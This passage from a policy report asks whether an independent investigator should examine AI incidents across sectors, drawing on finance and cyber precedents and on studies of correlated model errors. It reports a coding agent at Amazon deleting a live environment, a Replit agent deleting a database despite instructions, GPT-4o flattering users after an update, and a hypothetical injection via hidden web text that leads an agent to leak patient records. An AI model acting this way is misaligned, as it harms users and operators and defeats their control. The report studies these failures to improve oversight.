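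Enforcement has supplied other explanations. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A technician had copied new software to seven of the firm's eight servers, and the eighth reactivated old code that flooded the market with orders. The public learned these details from an SEC order of October 2013 that fined the firm $12 million. The order is clear, and other firms could learn a good deal from it. But it took more than a year, and because it was a settlement, Knight had a say in what it contained. Its main purpose was to set out which rules the firm had broken, so there might have been no public account if Knight had broken none.

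### A safety board for finance

In November 2008, during the financial crisis, the MIT finance professor Andrew Lo proposed to Congress a "Capital Markets Safety Board" modelled on the NTSB. He developed the idea with two colleagues in *The National Transportation Safety Board* (Fielding, Lo and Yang, 2011), which credits the NTSB's influence to several features that finance could copy. These include its separation from the regulators, its use of outside experts to supplement a small staff, and its practice of letting manufacturers, operators and unions join an investigation as "parties", who contribute technical knowledge and see the facts as they emerge. Fuller, in *New Investigatory Power for the NTSB*, writes that independent reports help to "guard the guardians", meaning the regulators who oversee an industry.

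Proponents of an NTSB-style investigator for finance point to the fall in transport deaths since the NTSB began, but better engines, roads and training also contributed to that fall. Finance also has fewer comparable cases to learn from. An investigator can study hundreds of engine failures, while banking crises are rare and differ from each other in important ways.

Without a standing board, each investigation has had to start afresh. Congress set up a temporary commission to investigate the 2008 financial crisis. In January 2011, its six Democratic appointees endorsed the report and its four Republican appointees dissented. A standing board might also have split, as Canada's aviation board did over the Gander crash, but it would have started with a method and trained staff.

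Confidentiality would be harder to manage in finance than in transport. Trading records show what a firm owns and how it makes its decisions, and competitors could profit from either. The NTSB's party system would need to change, since a bank that joined an inquiry might see a rival's positions. US law forbids the CFTC from publishing data that would reveal a particular trader's business. The flash crash report did not name the mutual fund company, but reporters had identified it within about a week of the crash. HSSIB can keep a hospital anonymous by leaving its name out of a report because many hospitals are alike, but very few firms could have sold $4.1 billion of futures in one afternoon. A financial investigator could explain how an incident happened without publishing the trades, though outsiders would then find it harder to check the analysis.

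In finance, unlike in aviation, news of an investigation could itself cause harm through the market's reaction. If an investigator announces that it is examining a bank's faulty risk model, depositors may withdraw their money and bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. An urgent warning about a flaw in a widely used trading program might also show other traders how to exploit it. We can't judge how serious this risk is from the flash crash inquiry. Its preliminary report caused no panic, but it concerned the workings of a market that had already recovered, and nobody's savings depended on the findings. An investigator could first warn the firms and regulators concerned privately and publish later, as long as the law set a deadline for publication.

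Regulators would add that they already have the data, staff and legal powers, so a new board would duplicate their work. But they also wrote many of the rules that an investigation might have to question. In 2005 the SEC adopted a rule that linked the share exchanges by requiring them to respect each other's best prices, and by 2010 trading was spread across many venues. It was reasonable to ask whether the rule had made that year's flash crash worse, but awkward for the SEC's own staff to answer.

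Regulators can still be frank about their own failures. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, and seven weeks later the Federal Reserve, which had supervised it, published a review that faulted its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. But the official in charge of the review also blamed a loosening of the rules under his predecessor. He may well have been right, but an outside investigator could have reached the same conclusion without making readers wonder whether it was meant to settle an argument within the Fed.

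### Independence without breadth, and breadth without independence

The flash crash inquiry and HSSIB have almost opposite strengths. The inquiry was broad enough for its purpose because it covered two markets that usually had separate regulators and could follow the failure from one to the other. Working alone, the CFTC could have explained the futures price but not the one-cent shares. However, combining the two agencies did not make the investigators independent of the rules under review. HSSIB can criticise the CQC, the health department or the law, but it cannot follow a faulty product out of healthcare.

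An AI investigator that covered every sector from within a technology regulator would have the same weakness as the flash crash inquiry. It could trace a fault from a hospital to a bank, but would find it hard to say that the regulator's own approval process had let the fault through. Separating the investigator from the regulator would remove that conflict, as long as the law still gave it access to the regulator's data.

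Separation from regulators is only part of independence. HSSIB was legally separate when ministers decided to abolish it, and their plan would have affected its choice of topics as well as its place in the government. A broad remit does not seem to protect an investigator from politicians either. Argentina's government tried to cut back a board that covered four modes of transport, while England's tried to absorb one that covered a single sector. Both governments gave much the same reason, that too many public bodies were doing similar work. Both bodies survived after opposition in parliament.

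## Can a general investigator handle software failures that hit many sectors?

A flaw in widely used software can affect hospitals, banks and government offices on the same day, so it is the closest precedent for a fault in an AI model that all of them use. All-hazards boards in the Netherlands and Finland have taken on digital cases, while the United States, Australia and the European Union have set up separate bodies for cyber incidents.

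### The Dutch Safety Board and Citrix

The American company Citrix makes software that lets staff log in to their employer's network from outside. On 17 December 2019 it announced a flaw that let intruders take over the server running the software. About 80% of Dutch central government organisations and two-thirds of municipalities and provinces used the product, along with hospitals, schools and companies. Citrix had no permanent fix, and attackers could work out the flaw from the temporary fix it published. A month later the National Cyber Security Centre advised Dutch users to switch off their Citrix servers.

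The Dutch Safety Board published *Kwetsbaar door software* (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, 2021) 17 months after it began investigating in July 2020. The board's remit covers events that kill or injure people, damage things or the environment, or create a danger of doing so. A software flaw fits this remit awkwardly, although Dutch case law helps by counting information as a thing. The board already had some experience with digital failures from its work on computer outages in hospitals, *Patiëntveiligheid bij ICT-uitval in ziekenhuizen* (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, 2020).

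The board got most of its technical knowledge from outside. Its investigators took a two-day course from a security firm, and the project team of 12 had one technical specialist. Six outside advisers met the team four times. They included a former head of military intelligence, a bank's head of information security and a professor who studies how governments and companies manage cybersecurity. The team did no forensic work on the software or the servers, and relied on what security firms and the affected organisations had found.

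The investigators did have their own methods, including CAST, which maps who is supposed to control a risk, from the manufacturer up to the legislators, and looks for gaps between them. The biggest gap concerned warnings. Citrix could not reach all its customers because it lacked contact details for some of them. Citrix and a group of volunteer researchers told the National Cyber Security Centre which organisations were still vulnerable, expecting the centre to warn them. The centre warned only central government and providers of vital services, because it believed the law allowed it to do no more. A hospital investigator might have discovered the same legal limit, but would have had little reason to check whether municipalities and ordinary companies were missing warnings too.

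The board also drew on experience in other sectors for its advice. It wanted software makers to track where their components came from and where they went, as food producers do, so that parts known to be faulty would not end up in new products. It also proposed that the government manage digital security under a law like the one for public spending.

The investigators had more trouble getting evidence from abroad. They analysed about 1,200 documents and interviewed more than 40 people, and most of those they approached cooperated. But during the investigation they could not reach Fortinet, Palo Alto or F5, which they wanted to compare with Citrix. Fortinet and F5 later commented on the draft, but the board never reached Palo Alto. Dutch law lets the board demand documents, but that power is of limited use when a company keeps its engineers and records in another country. A Dutch investigator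 looking into an American AI model would have the same problem.

The board made seven recommendations. It asked the Dutch cabinet and organisations that use software to ensure that every potential victim is warned, and two European commissioners to make manufacturers legally responsible for flaws. It also asked software makers to develop good practices together and warn all their customers about flaws, sending this advice to the manufacturers involved in the incidents, the open-source projects concerned and a trade association for software companies. The association, BSA (2022), supported the aim of the investigation but pointed out that Citrix had not been a member.

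The report's effect is hard to judge. In Rijksoverheid's *Beleidsreactie OVV Rapport 'Kwetsbaar door software'* (2022), the cabinet said it was widening the cyber centre's power to warn organisations. But the bill to do this, which it sent to parliament in April 2022, followed its own review of the law in 2021, so the report may only have strengthened the case for it. The European Commission had also announced a law on the security of digital products three months before the report.

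The board also looked at how other Dutch bodies investigated digital incidents. The data protection authority checked whether organisations had obeyed the law, while forensic firms usually worked for the victim or its insurer and kept their reports confidential. Most of the evaluations the board read listed precautions an organisation had failed to take but did not explain why it had not taken them. One exception came from a sector regulator, the education inspectorate, after an attack on Maastricht University in December 2019. The inspectorate found that layers of management made it hard for university leaders to see how good their security was. Other universities could learn from this because they are organised in much the same way. The inspectorate knew how universities work, so it was probably better placed than a general investigator to notice this problem.

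### The Helsinki data breach

On 30 April 2024 the City of Helsinki discovered that someone had broken into the network of its education division. That July the Finnish government appointed an independent group, attached to the Safety Investigation Authority, to investigate. According to NCSC-FI, the national cyber security centre, this was the first such investigation of a major cyber incident in Finland. The authority had already used the same procedure to investigate the Covid-19 epidemic, so the government did not need to create a new institution.

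The group's June 2025 report found that the breach affected about 300,000 people, far more than earlier estimates, and that the city could have detected the intruder's preparations weeks earlier, according to MTV Uutiset. The head of the group said it had not looked into guilt, which was a matter for the police. The City of Helsinki's *Authority launches preliminary investigation into data breach* reports that the police were investigating the break-in and, separately, whether the city had been negligent.

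In its annual report, the city of Helsinki blamed the breach on weaknesses in the settings of a remote-access server, in network separation and in monitoring. *Tilintarkastuskertomus 2024* (2025), by the city's auditors, Helsingin kaupungin tarkastusvirasto, adds that the city's own inquiries had not established who was supposed to oversee the server. Besides examining the settings, an investigator has to ask how a large organisation can lose track of who is responsible for a machine connected to the internet.

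The group's four recommendations were meant to apply beyond Helsinki. They covered communication, guidance on data management, its coordination and monitoring, and ways for public bodies to find and fix gaps in their security, according to City of Helsinki's *Safety Investigation Authority of Finland finishes investigation report on Helsinki data breach*. The city responded that the recommendations matched what it was already doing. If so, they do not show that the investigation improved anything.

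Helsinki was easier to investigate than Citrix because one public body in the investigators' own country held most of the evidence, and they did not have to trace a product's use beyond schools to hospitals or banks. The inquiry shows that an all-hazards board can investigate a digital failure at short notice, but gives little evidence of how such a board would handle one that hit several sectors.

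### Three bodies for cyber incidents

The United States, Australia and the European Union wanted people who already knew the subject. They chose different legal arrangements.

| | US Cyber Safety Review Board | Australian Cyber Incident Review Board | EU Cybersecurity Incident Review Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Presidential order, 2021 | Act of Parliament, 2024 | EU regulation, in force since February 2025 |
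| **Who investigates** | Officials and industry experts, part-time | Board members and outside experts | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| **Who can start a review** | President or homeland security secretary | The board, on terms approved by the minister | European Commission or a network of national crisis authorities, with the consent of affected countries |
| **Power to demand evidence** | None | Documents from companies involved | None of its own |
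| **Status in 2026** | Disbanded | Members appointed in May | In force |

The US government modelled its board on the NTSB, but the resemblance was loose. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022 with 15 members. Some were senior officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, while others worked for companies including Google, Microsoft and Verizon. All of them kept their ordinary jobs. The board therefore had strong expertise from the start, but many members worked for organisations it might need to investigate.

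The board's first case showed the difficulty. President Biden's order told it to begin with the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian intruders used a software company's updates to enter government networks, including those of the Department of Homeland Security. The department instead had the board examine Log4j, free software used in a great many products, in which researchers had found a serious flaw in late 2021. The department said that others had already studied SolarWinds closely. Log4j was worth investigating, but the department could not easily show that its choice was disinterested, and an NTSB that belonged to the Department of Transportation would have had similar trouble.

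The Log4j report of July 2022 made 19 recommendations and predicted that vulnerable copies of the software would remain in use for a decade or longer. A second report, in 2023, explained how Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included several teenagers, had broken into large companies with simple tricks such as taking over employees' phone numbers. Both reports dealt with weaknesses common to many sectors.

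The third report, published in April 2024, was the most critical. Chinese hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read the email of 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Its deputy chair, who worked for Google, stood aside because Google competes with Microsoft, and another member took her place. Microsoft's president later told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. A panel with members from industry can therefore criticise a powerful company severely if members with conflicts of interest step aside. An AI board might find this harder, because the leading developers compete with one another and many independent experts have worked for one of them or received funding from one.

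The board learned a great deal in the same case without subpoena power, the legal power to compel witnesses and documents. Microsoft cooperated, and had good reasons to, since it sells heavily to the US government. But it had published a theory of how the hackers got the key, and took months to correct it after telling the board that it had no evidence for the theory. Neither Microsoft nor the board ever established how they got it. A subpoena could not have produced logs that no longer existed, though it would have mattered more if Microsoft had refused to talk. The Department of Homeland Security asked Congress in 2023 for a limited subpoena power for the board, and Congress did not grant it.

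In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The dismissal memo ended the membership of several advisory committees and cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. It also invited members to reapply, Security Magazine reported. At the time, the board was still investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked operation that had penetrated at least nine large American telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*. Four Democratic senators asked for the board's return that May, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025), but a year later The Record still described the board as disbanded.

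Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* argues that dismissing the CSRB's members derailed its Salt Typhoon inquiry. The board's legal basis was so weak that one memo was enough to remove them all. British ministers, by contrast, needed an Act of Parliament to abolish HSSIB, and opponents used the time to change the ministers' minds. A government can still close an investigator established by statute, but it has to defend the closure in public.

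Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board is established by statute. The Australian Government Directory's *Cyber Incident Review Board* lists the chair's term as running until April 2030, past the next federal election. The Department of Home Affairs' *Cyber Incident Review Board* states that the board does not assign blame and that the department supplies its secretariat. The minister must also approve the terms of each review. Unlike an air-accident investigator, the board therefore depends on the government for both its staff and its choice of cases.

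Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board has drawn members from industry, much as the Americans did. The Department of Home Affairs' *Cyber Incident Review Board established* lists members from Boeing Australia, the national broadband company, a logistics group, an electricity distributor, a law firm and a university. The chair is the head of information security at Telstra, the country's largest phone company. Under the Australian Government's *Cyber Security (Cyber Incident Review Board) Rules 2025*, the chair sits on every review panel, alongside selected board members and outside experts. If hackers broke into Telstra or one of its competitors, she would have an obvious conflict of interest. The rules also provide for outside experts to disclose their interests, but disclosure does not remove a conflict. The board had no members until May 2026, so it is too early to judge its work.

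The European mechanism is a procedure with no dedicated board. When asked, ENISA reviews the threats, known flaws and response in a particular incident and reports to the relevant parties, according to Roschier's *Cyber Solidarity Act*. This suits incidents that spread across borders, because ENISA already works with the national authorities that hold the evidence. But countries can withhold consent, and a country whose agency handled an incident badly would have a reason to do so.

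### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that up to 8.5 million devices were affected, according to SBS's *Kunnen we een herhaling van de CrowdStrike chaos vermijden?*. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed treatment and some banks' services stopped working. There was no attacker, and Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2024), sent to the Dutch parliament on the day of the outage, reported that officials had found no sign of intent.

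CrowdStrike investigated its own failure and published a preliminary review within five days, as RTTNews' *CrowdStrike's Major Software Outage* (2024) reported, and a fuller analysis in August. The update contained instructions for spotting threats, and a bug in the tool for checking them let a faulty set through, according to Computable. The instructions made the software look for a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20. CrowdStrike had also sent the update to all its customers at once instead of testing it on a small group first. It promised to release updates in stages and hired two outside firms to review its code.

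This technical explanation was fast and useful, and no government body could have produced it as quickly. Others examined smaller parts of the event. A US congressional subcommittee questioned a CrowdStrike executive, the US Department of Transportation looked into how Delta Air Lines had treated stranded passengers, and Britain's financial regulator published lessons for the firms it supervises. In September the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024) informed the Dutch parliament about the outage and two other digital incidents.

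None of these inquiries set out to explain the outage across sectors. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other American airlines recovered much sooner. Delta sued CrowdStrike, which blamed the airline's own systems for the slow recovery. Both could be partly right, because the faulty update caused the outage at all the affected companies, but problems specific to Delta may have prolonged it there. A court can decide whether CrowdStrike should pay Delta, but it has no reason to find out what Delta did differently from a hospital or bank that recovered in a day.

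Nor was any of them responsible for explaining why so many essential services had come to depend on one product. Perhaps regulators, auditors or insurers had encouraged organisations to buy this kind of software without noticing how many would choose the same supplier. A Dutch government threat assessment in Officiële bekendmakingen later warned about large outages caused by such "monocultures". A safety investigator would need to go further and trace the decisions that had created the danger.

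A third unanswered question is why the industry had not learned from an earlier failure. In April 2010 a faulty update from another security company, McAfee, disabled Windows computers in businesses, police forces and hospitals. There was no public investigation, so people outside McAfee had little information to act on. If an independent investigator had published findings on the case, customers might have insisted on staged updates long before 2024.

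A general investigator could probably have answered the questions about dependence and recovery. They resemble the questions the Dutch board examined in the Citrix case, and answering them depends more on interviews, contracts and comparisons between sectors than on being able to read CrowdStrike's code. To check the company's technical account, an investigator would have needed its own software engineers and a right to see the code and test records. It would have needed that right even with the help of borrowed advisers, who can suggest questions but can't compel a company to open its files.

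AI increases the need for such access, because outsiders can't work out from a model's answers alone how its developer trained, tested or changed it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving a US government agency extensive access to test the model, some access to its inner workings, and the developer's documents and test results. But the proposal covers only threats to national security, so it would not apply to a model that misread hospital records. It would also let the agency order developers to make changes, a power that accident investigators don't have.

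What an investigator can examine also depends on how the law defines an incident. Australia's law defines a cyber security incident largely in terms of unauthorised access or interference, so a supplier's mistake might not qualify. The EU's definition also covers events that make data or services unavailable, with or without an attacker, but it might still exclude an AI model that stays online and gives wrong answers. A law creating an AI investigator would therefore need to define incidents by the harm they cause or could cause.

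## Do AI failures in different sectors have the same causes?

The case for a single AI investigator depends largely on failures in different sectors having shared causes, such as a flaw in a model that both hospitals and banks use. If most causes are specific to one sector, sectoral investigators would lose little by working separately. Nobody has measured what proportion of failures have shared causes. Experiments show that different language models often make the same mistakes, but records of real incidents seldom contain enough detail to show why they happened.

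### How causes come to be shared

The simplest way for failures in different sectors to share a cause is for one model to be sold inside many products. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported that Whisper, a speech model from OpenAI, invented words or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. By then, other companies had built Whisper into their products, including a tool that wrote up medical consultations. A hospital and a call centre could therefore have received invented sentences from two suppliers' products without knowing that both used the same model.

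An update can also introduce a flaw everywhere at once. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, after which the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had combined to cause the problem. A customer could have noticed the flattery but not traced its cause, because the evidence was in OpenAI's training records.

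Rival models can have the same weakness too. Developers train on overlapping data and use similar methods, such as rewarding answers that people rate highly, which may favour agreeable answers over correct ones. Some also train smaller models on the output of larger ones, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that this can pass on defects. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) treats the failure of one popular model separately from linked failures of several models. A register of who uses which model would help an investigator trace a fault in one product, but would not reveal that two competing products had the same fault.

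Local causes arise after the model leaves its developer. A hospital may use a tool on patients unlike those in the tool's training data, or a bank may give nobody the authority to switch a model off. Most banks are unprepared to stop or report a failing model, according to a survey by the software company Wolters Kluwer (covered in Crosman, 2026, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*). Bank leaders have also begun to worry that bored staff will miss the mistakes of models that are usually right (Crosman, 2026, *Another potential AI problem*).

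Pilots, ships' officers and drivers have all failed to check automated systems, so a local cause can still occur in many sectors. It differs from a shared cause in its remedy. If a hospital and a bank have both stopped checking a model's output, each has to change its own routine, and no supplier can do that for them.

Most incidents probably have both causes that are shared across sectors and causes that are local to one. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, into three groups. System factors include training data, the developer's standing instructions and the code that connects a model to its tools. Contextual factors include an unclear request, excessive access or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are the agent's own misreadings and bad decisions. For example, hidden text on a web page might trick a hospital's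 agent into sending a patient's records to a stranger. The developer's filter might have missed the text, which is a shared cause because it could happen to any customer, and the hospital might have given the agent access to records it did not need, which is a local cause. An investigator would have to classify each cause, not the whole incident, as shared or local.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

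*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may only mean that certain wrong answers are tempting.

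Kim and colleagues simulated a job market to see what such agreement could do outside a test. Each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable, so error probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but no single employer could have seen the pattern in its own records.

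Buying from different developers may give less protection than we would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 models from five families as they judged whether claims were true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

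If two models each accepted 10% of false claims and their errors were unrelated, both would accept the same 1%. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method, the average error correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Those correlations would raise the share of false claims that both models accept to 4.2% for the same family and 3.3% for different families. Choosing the second model from a different family would therefore remove less than a quarter of the shared errors, while a more accurate second model could remove more. In the tests, pairs from different families accepted 8.9% of false claims together, and pairs from the same family accepted 9.8% with that method and 8.4% with the other.

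Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), whereas the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a few faulty answer keys would produce the same pattern. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine models that graded text. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and together they supplied about as much information as two independent models would have.

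In finance, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 64 trading scenarios. After accounting for how each model responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the researchers found that more capable models behaved more alike. Coming from the same provider made no significant difference to how alike two models were, although with only 21 pairs the study could have missed a modest effect.

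They then put AI traders into a simulated market. When the traders read neutral commentary, they kept prices closer to true values than random trading did. When every trader read commentary falsely claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the level under random trading. The traders' shared information had caused the failure, so an investigator who examined only the models and their suppliers might have missed the cause.

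The customer's instructions can also be a shared cause. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same program, and found that the programs failed together far more often than would be expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They tested 48 programs, written by various models in three programming languages, on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 if their errors had been independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. If two hospitals gave different models the same vague national guideline, both models might fail for the same reason, and changing supplier would not help.

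Variety among the programs still helped somewhat. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from groups of three, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131.

Together these experiments make it plausible that failures in different sectors share causes, even where the products differ. They cannot show how often this happens, because they give every model the same questions, whereas a hospital and a bank ask their models different questions and have different staff to catch errors.

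### What incident records can support

Real incidents would be better evidence, but most of what the public knows about them comes from the press. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) draws on the three main public collections of incidents, all of which rely on news reports. Journalists can usually establish who was harmed and which company was involved, but they rarely see the logs, and few have reason to ask which version of a model was running.

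Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and accept that it has fallen short of its original aim of helping developers avoid each other's mistakes. Its editors have tried to get explanations from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have any official response. Richards and colleagues also mention the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Carl Macrae was able to identify 24 sources of risk in that case because official investigators had published their findings on its causes, which the database could not have supplied.

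Press coverage also affects which incidents enter the database at all. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents from the database to companies listed in the United States. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 78% of them. Reporters write more about famous companies, so this figure may overstate the four companies' share of failures. Failures that a company fixed quietly never reach the database. Company filings do little to fill the gap, since companies specifically mentioned only four of the 307 incidents in their filings in the following year.

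De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) made the most ambitious attempt to find causes in these records, in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. They matched 214 workplace incidents to tasks in 12 sectors and asked workers familiar with each task what they wanted from an AI system, for example whether it should be imaginative or practical. OpenAI's GPT-5 then read the news reports and judged whether the system had shown the opposite of a trait workers wanted, and whether the incident would have happened without that mismatch. By this test, such mismatches contributed to 84% of the incidents.

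In 59% of the tasks with a poor fit, workers wanted a precise system and got a basic one, the most common problem. Problems also differed by sector. Lawyers had trouble with systems that invented references, while human resources systems made fast decisions without explaining them. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attributed about three-quarters of the poor fits to developers' design choices.

This is weak evidence for a widespread shared cause. Saying that a system was "basic" when the worker wanted "precise" is close to saying again that it made a mistake. The researchers checked GPT-5's judgements and mostly agreed with them, but they relied on the same news reports. The developers in the study were 197 survey participants who had not necessarily built any of the systems that failed. Their preferences suggest how such systems might come to suit workers badly, but don't show that this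 happened in any particular case.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. It contains 487 records of events involving AI agents and similar systems, including 92 in which a system failed without any attacker. The paper does not estimate failure rates or the effects of particular causes, because its authors do not know how often people used the systems without trouble. Records like these can establish that a type of failure has happened, and sometimes that it has happened in more than one place, but not what proportion of failures have shared causes.

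### Three incidents

It can be hard to tell whether an incident's cause is specific to one sector. In May 2025 Serviceaide, which sells AI agents for IT support and other services, reported that it had exposed data belonging to Catholic Health, a hospital group in western New York. The AI Incident Database lists 483,000 affected patients and attributes the exposure to a misconfigured database in the company's system for running agents. No model gave a wrong answer. The fault lay with a supplier that also serves other industries, so other sectors may share the cause, but public accounts do not establish whether other customers' databases had the same settings.

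Well documented cases are harder to find in finance. HCLTech's *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* found no explicit references to AI incidents in the company filings it examined. Some detail again comes from enforcement. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general that no court had ruled on. She alleged that Earnest's lending model took account of the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. She also alleged that Earnest had trained models on arbitrary past decisions by its staff and had not tested them for unfair results.

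The infrastructure case comes from cloud computing, which many other services depend on. In December 2025 a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours in part of China. The *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an employee had broader permissions than expected. It then added safeguards, including a required review by a colleague before anyone changed a live system.

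| Incident | Possible shared causes | Local causes |
|---|---|---|
| **Healthcare:** Serviceaide and Catholic Health | The supplier's database settings and its checks on them | How the hospital group chose which data to share and supervised the supplier |
| **Finance:** Earnest | The common practice of training models on past human decisions | The choice to use college default rates, and the lack of testing |
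| **Infrastructure:** Amazon and Kiro | A coding agent's readiness to take destructive steps | Excessive permissions, and no second person to approve the change |

The Amazon case is the most likely of the three to involve a shared cause in how AI behaves. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar event in July 2025, when a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The AI Incident Database lists Amazon's outage among seven failures of AI agents and workflow software in its report for February to April 2026. Coding agents from different companies may delete things too readily, or each company may have made its own local mistake by giving its agent too much access. An investigator would need the agents' logs to distinguish between these explanations.

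A general investigator would have had much less to do in the Earnest case. A bank regulator could have found every local cause, and there was no common supplier whose product needed correcting. A hospital that trained a model on its own doctors' past decisions could still learn from a published account of the case. These three cases were chosen because information about them was available, so we cannot infer from them which pattern is more common.

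### How soon would anyone notice a pattern?

Even a genuine shared cause is hard to recognise from a single case. The following example is hypothetical. A flaw in a widely used model surfaces at random, on average 0.5 times a year in each of six sectors. An investigator who sees it once treats it as an oddity, but a second case within a year prompts a search for a common cause. If cases occur independently, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly k cases is

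P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

where λ is the average number of cases a year. An investigator who covers one sector has λ = 0.5:

- No cases: e^(−0.5) = 0.607
- One case: 0.5 × 0.607 = 0.303
- Two or more: 1 − 0.607 − 0.303 = 0.090, or 9%

Each sector's investigator therefore has a 91% chance of not seeing a second case. The probability that at least one of the six sees one is 1 − 0.910⁶, or 43%.

An investigator who sees every sector's cases has λ = 6 × 0.5 = 3:

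- No cases: e^(−3) = 0.050
- One case: 3 × 0.050 = 0.149, before rounding
- Two or more: 1 − 0.050 − 0.149 = 0.801, or 80%

Pooling the cases raises the chance of noticing the flaw within a year from 43% to 80%. The benefit depends on how often the flaw appears.

| Average cases per sector each year | A given sector body sees two or more | At least one of six does | A body that sees all cases does |
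|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 43% | 80% |
| 2 | 59% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

Pooling cases from different sectors helps most when the sectors share a flaw that is neither common nor very rare. If the flaw is common, a sectoral body will find it without pooling, and if it is very rare, even a body that sees every case will probably miss it. Pooling doesn't help find a cause that exists in only one sector.

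The calculation depends on who can see the cases, not on who investigated them. Six separate investigators who entered their cases in a shared database would have the same 80% chance of finding a second one, provided their reports described causes well enough for someone to match them. If only half the reports did, λ would fall from 3 to 1.5 and the chance to 44%, which is almost exactly what the six would achieve with no database if each recognised every case in its own sector. A single investigator would also need good descriptions, although its staff could more easily reopen a colleague's file to check a possible match.

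Current reporting forms would make it difficult to match failures that share a cause. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the European Commission's draft form initially asks what went wrong and what the likely cause is, while the OECD's framework has set categories such as human error and overreliance on the system. The same fault could therefore look like two unrelated faults on the two forms. Short labels can also create false matches. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that "the chatbot hallucinated" could refer to poisoned training data, a malicious prompt or badly written standing instructions, each of which needs a different remedy.

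*From model failure to system harm* proposes that healthcare reports identify the product and its version, the system's input and output, how the user responded and what happened next. A database for all sectors would also need the name and version of the underlying model, which a hospital may not know unless its supplier has to disclose it. Software could then suggest matches, as *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes for the AI Incident Database, but it could not fill in details missing from the records.

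AI developers have found related incidents without a common investigator. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security test without enough safeguards to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that once this was known, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. These companies do similar work and knew what to look for in their own records. A hospital reading about a bank's failure would need a much fuller description to recognise the same fault.

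## Who investigates AI incidents now?

No country appears to have a permanent body that investigates every kind of AI incident. Several governments require companies to report some incidents. Some AI laws also require an investigation, usually by the company that made the system.

### Reports under the EU's AI Act

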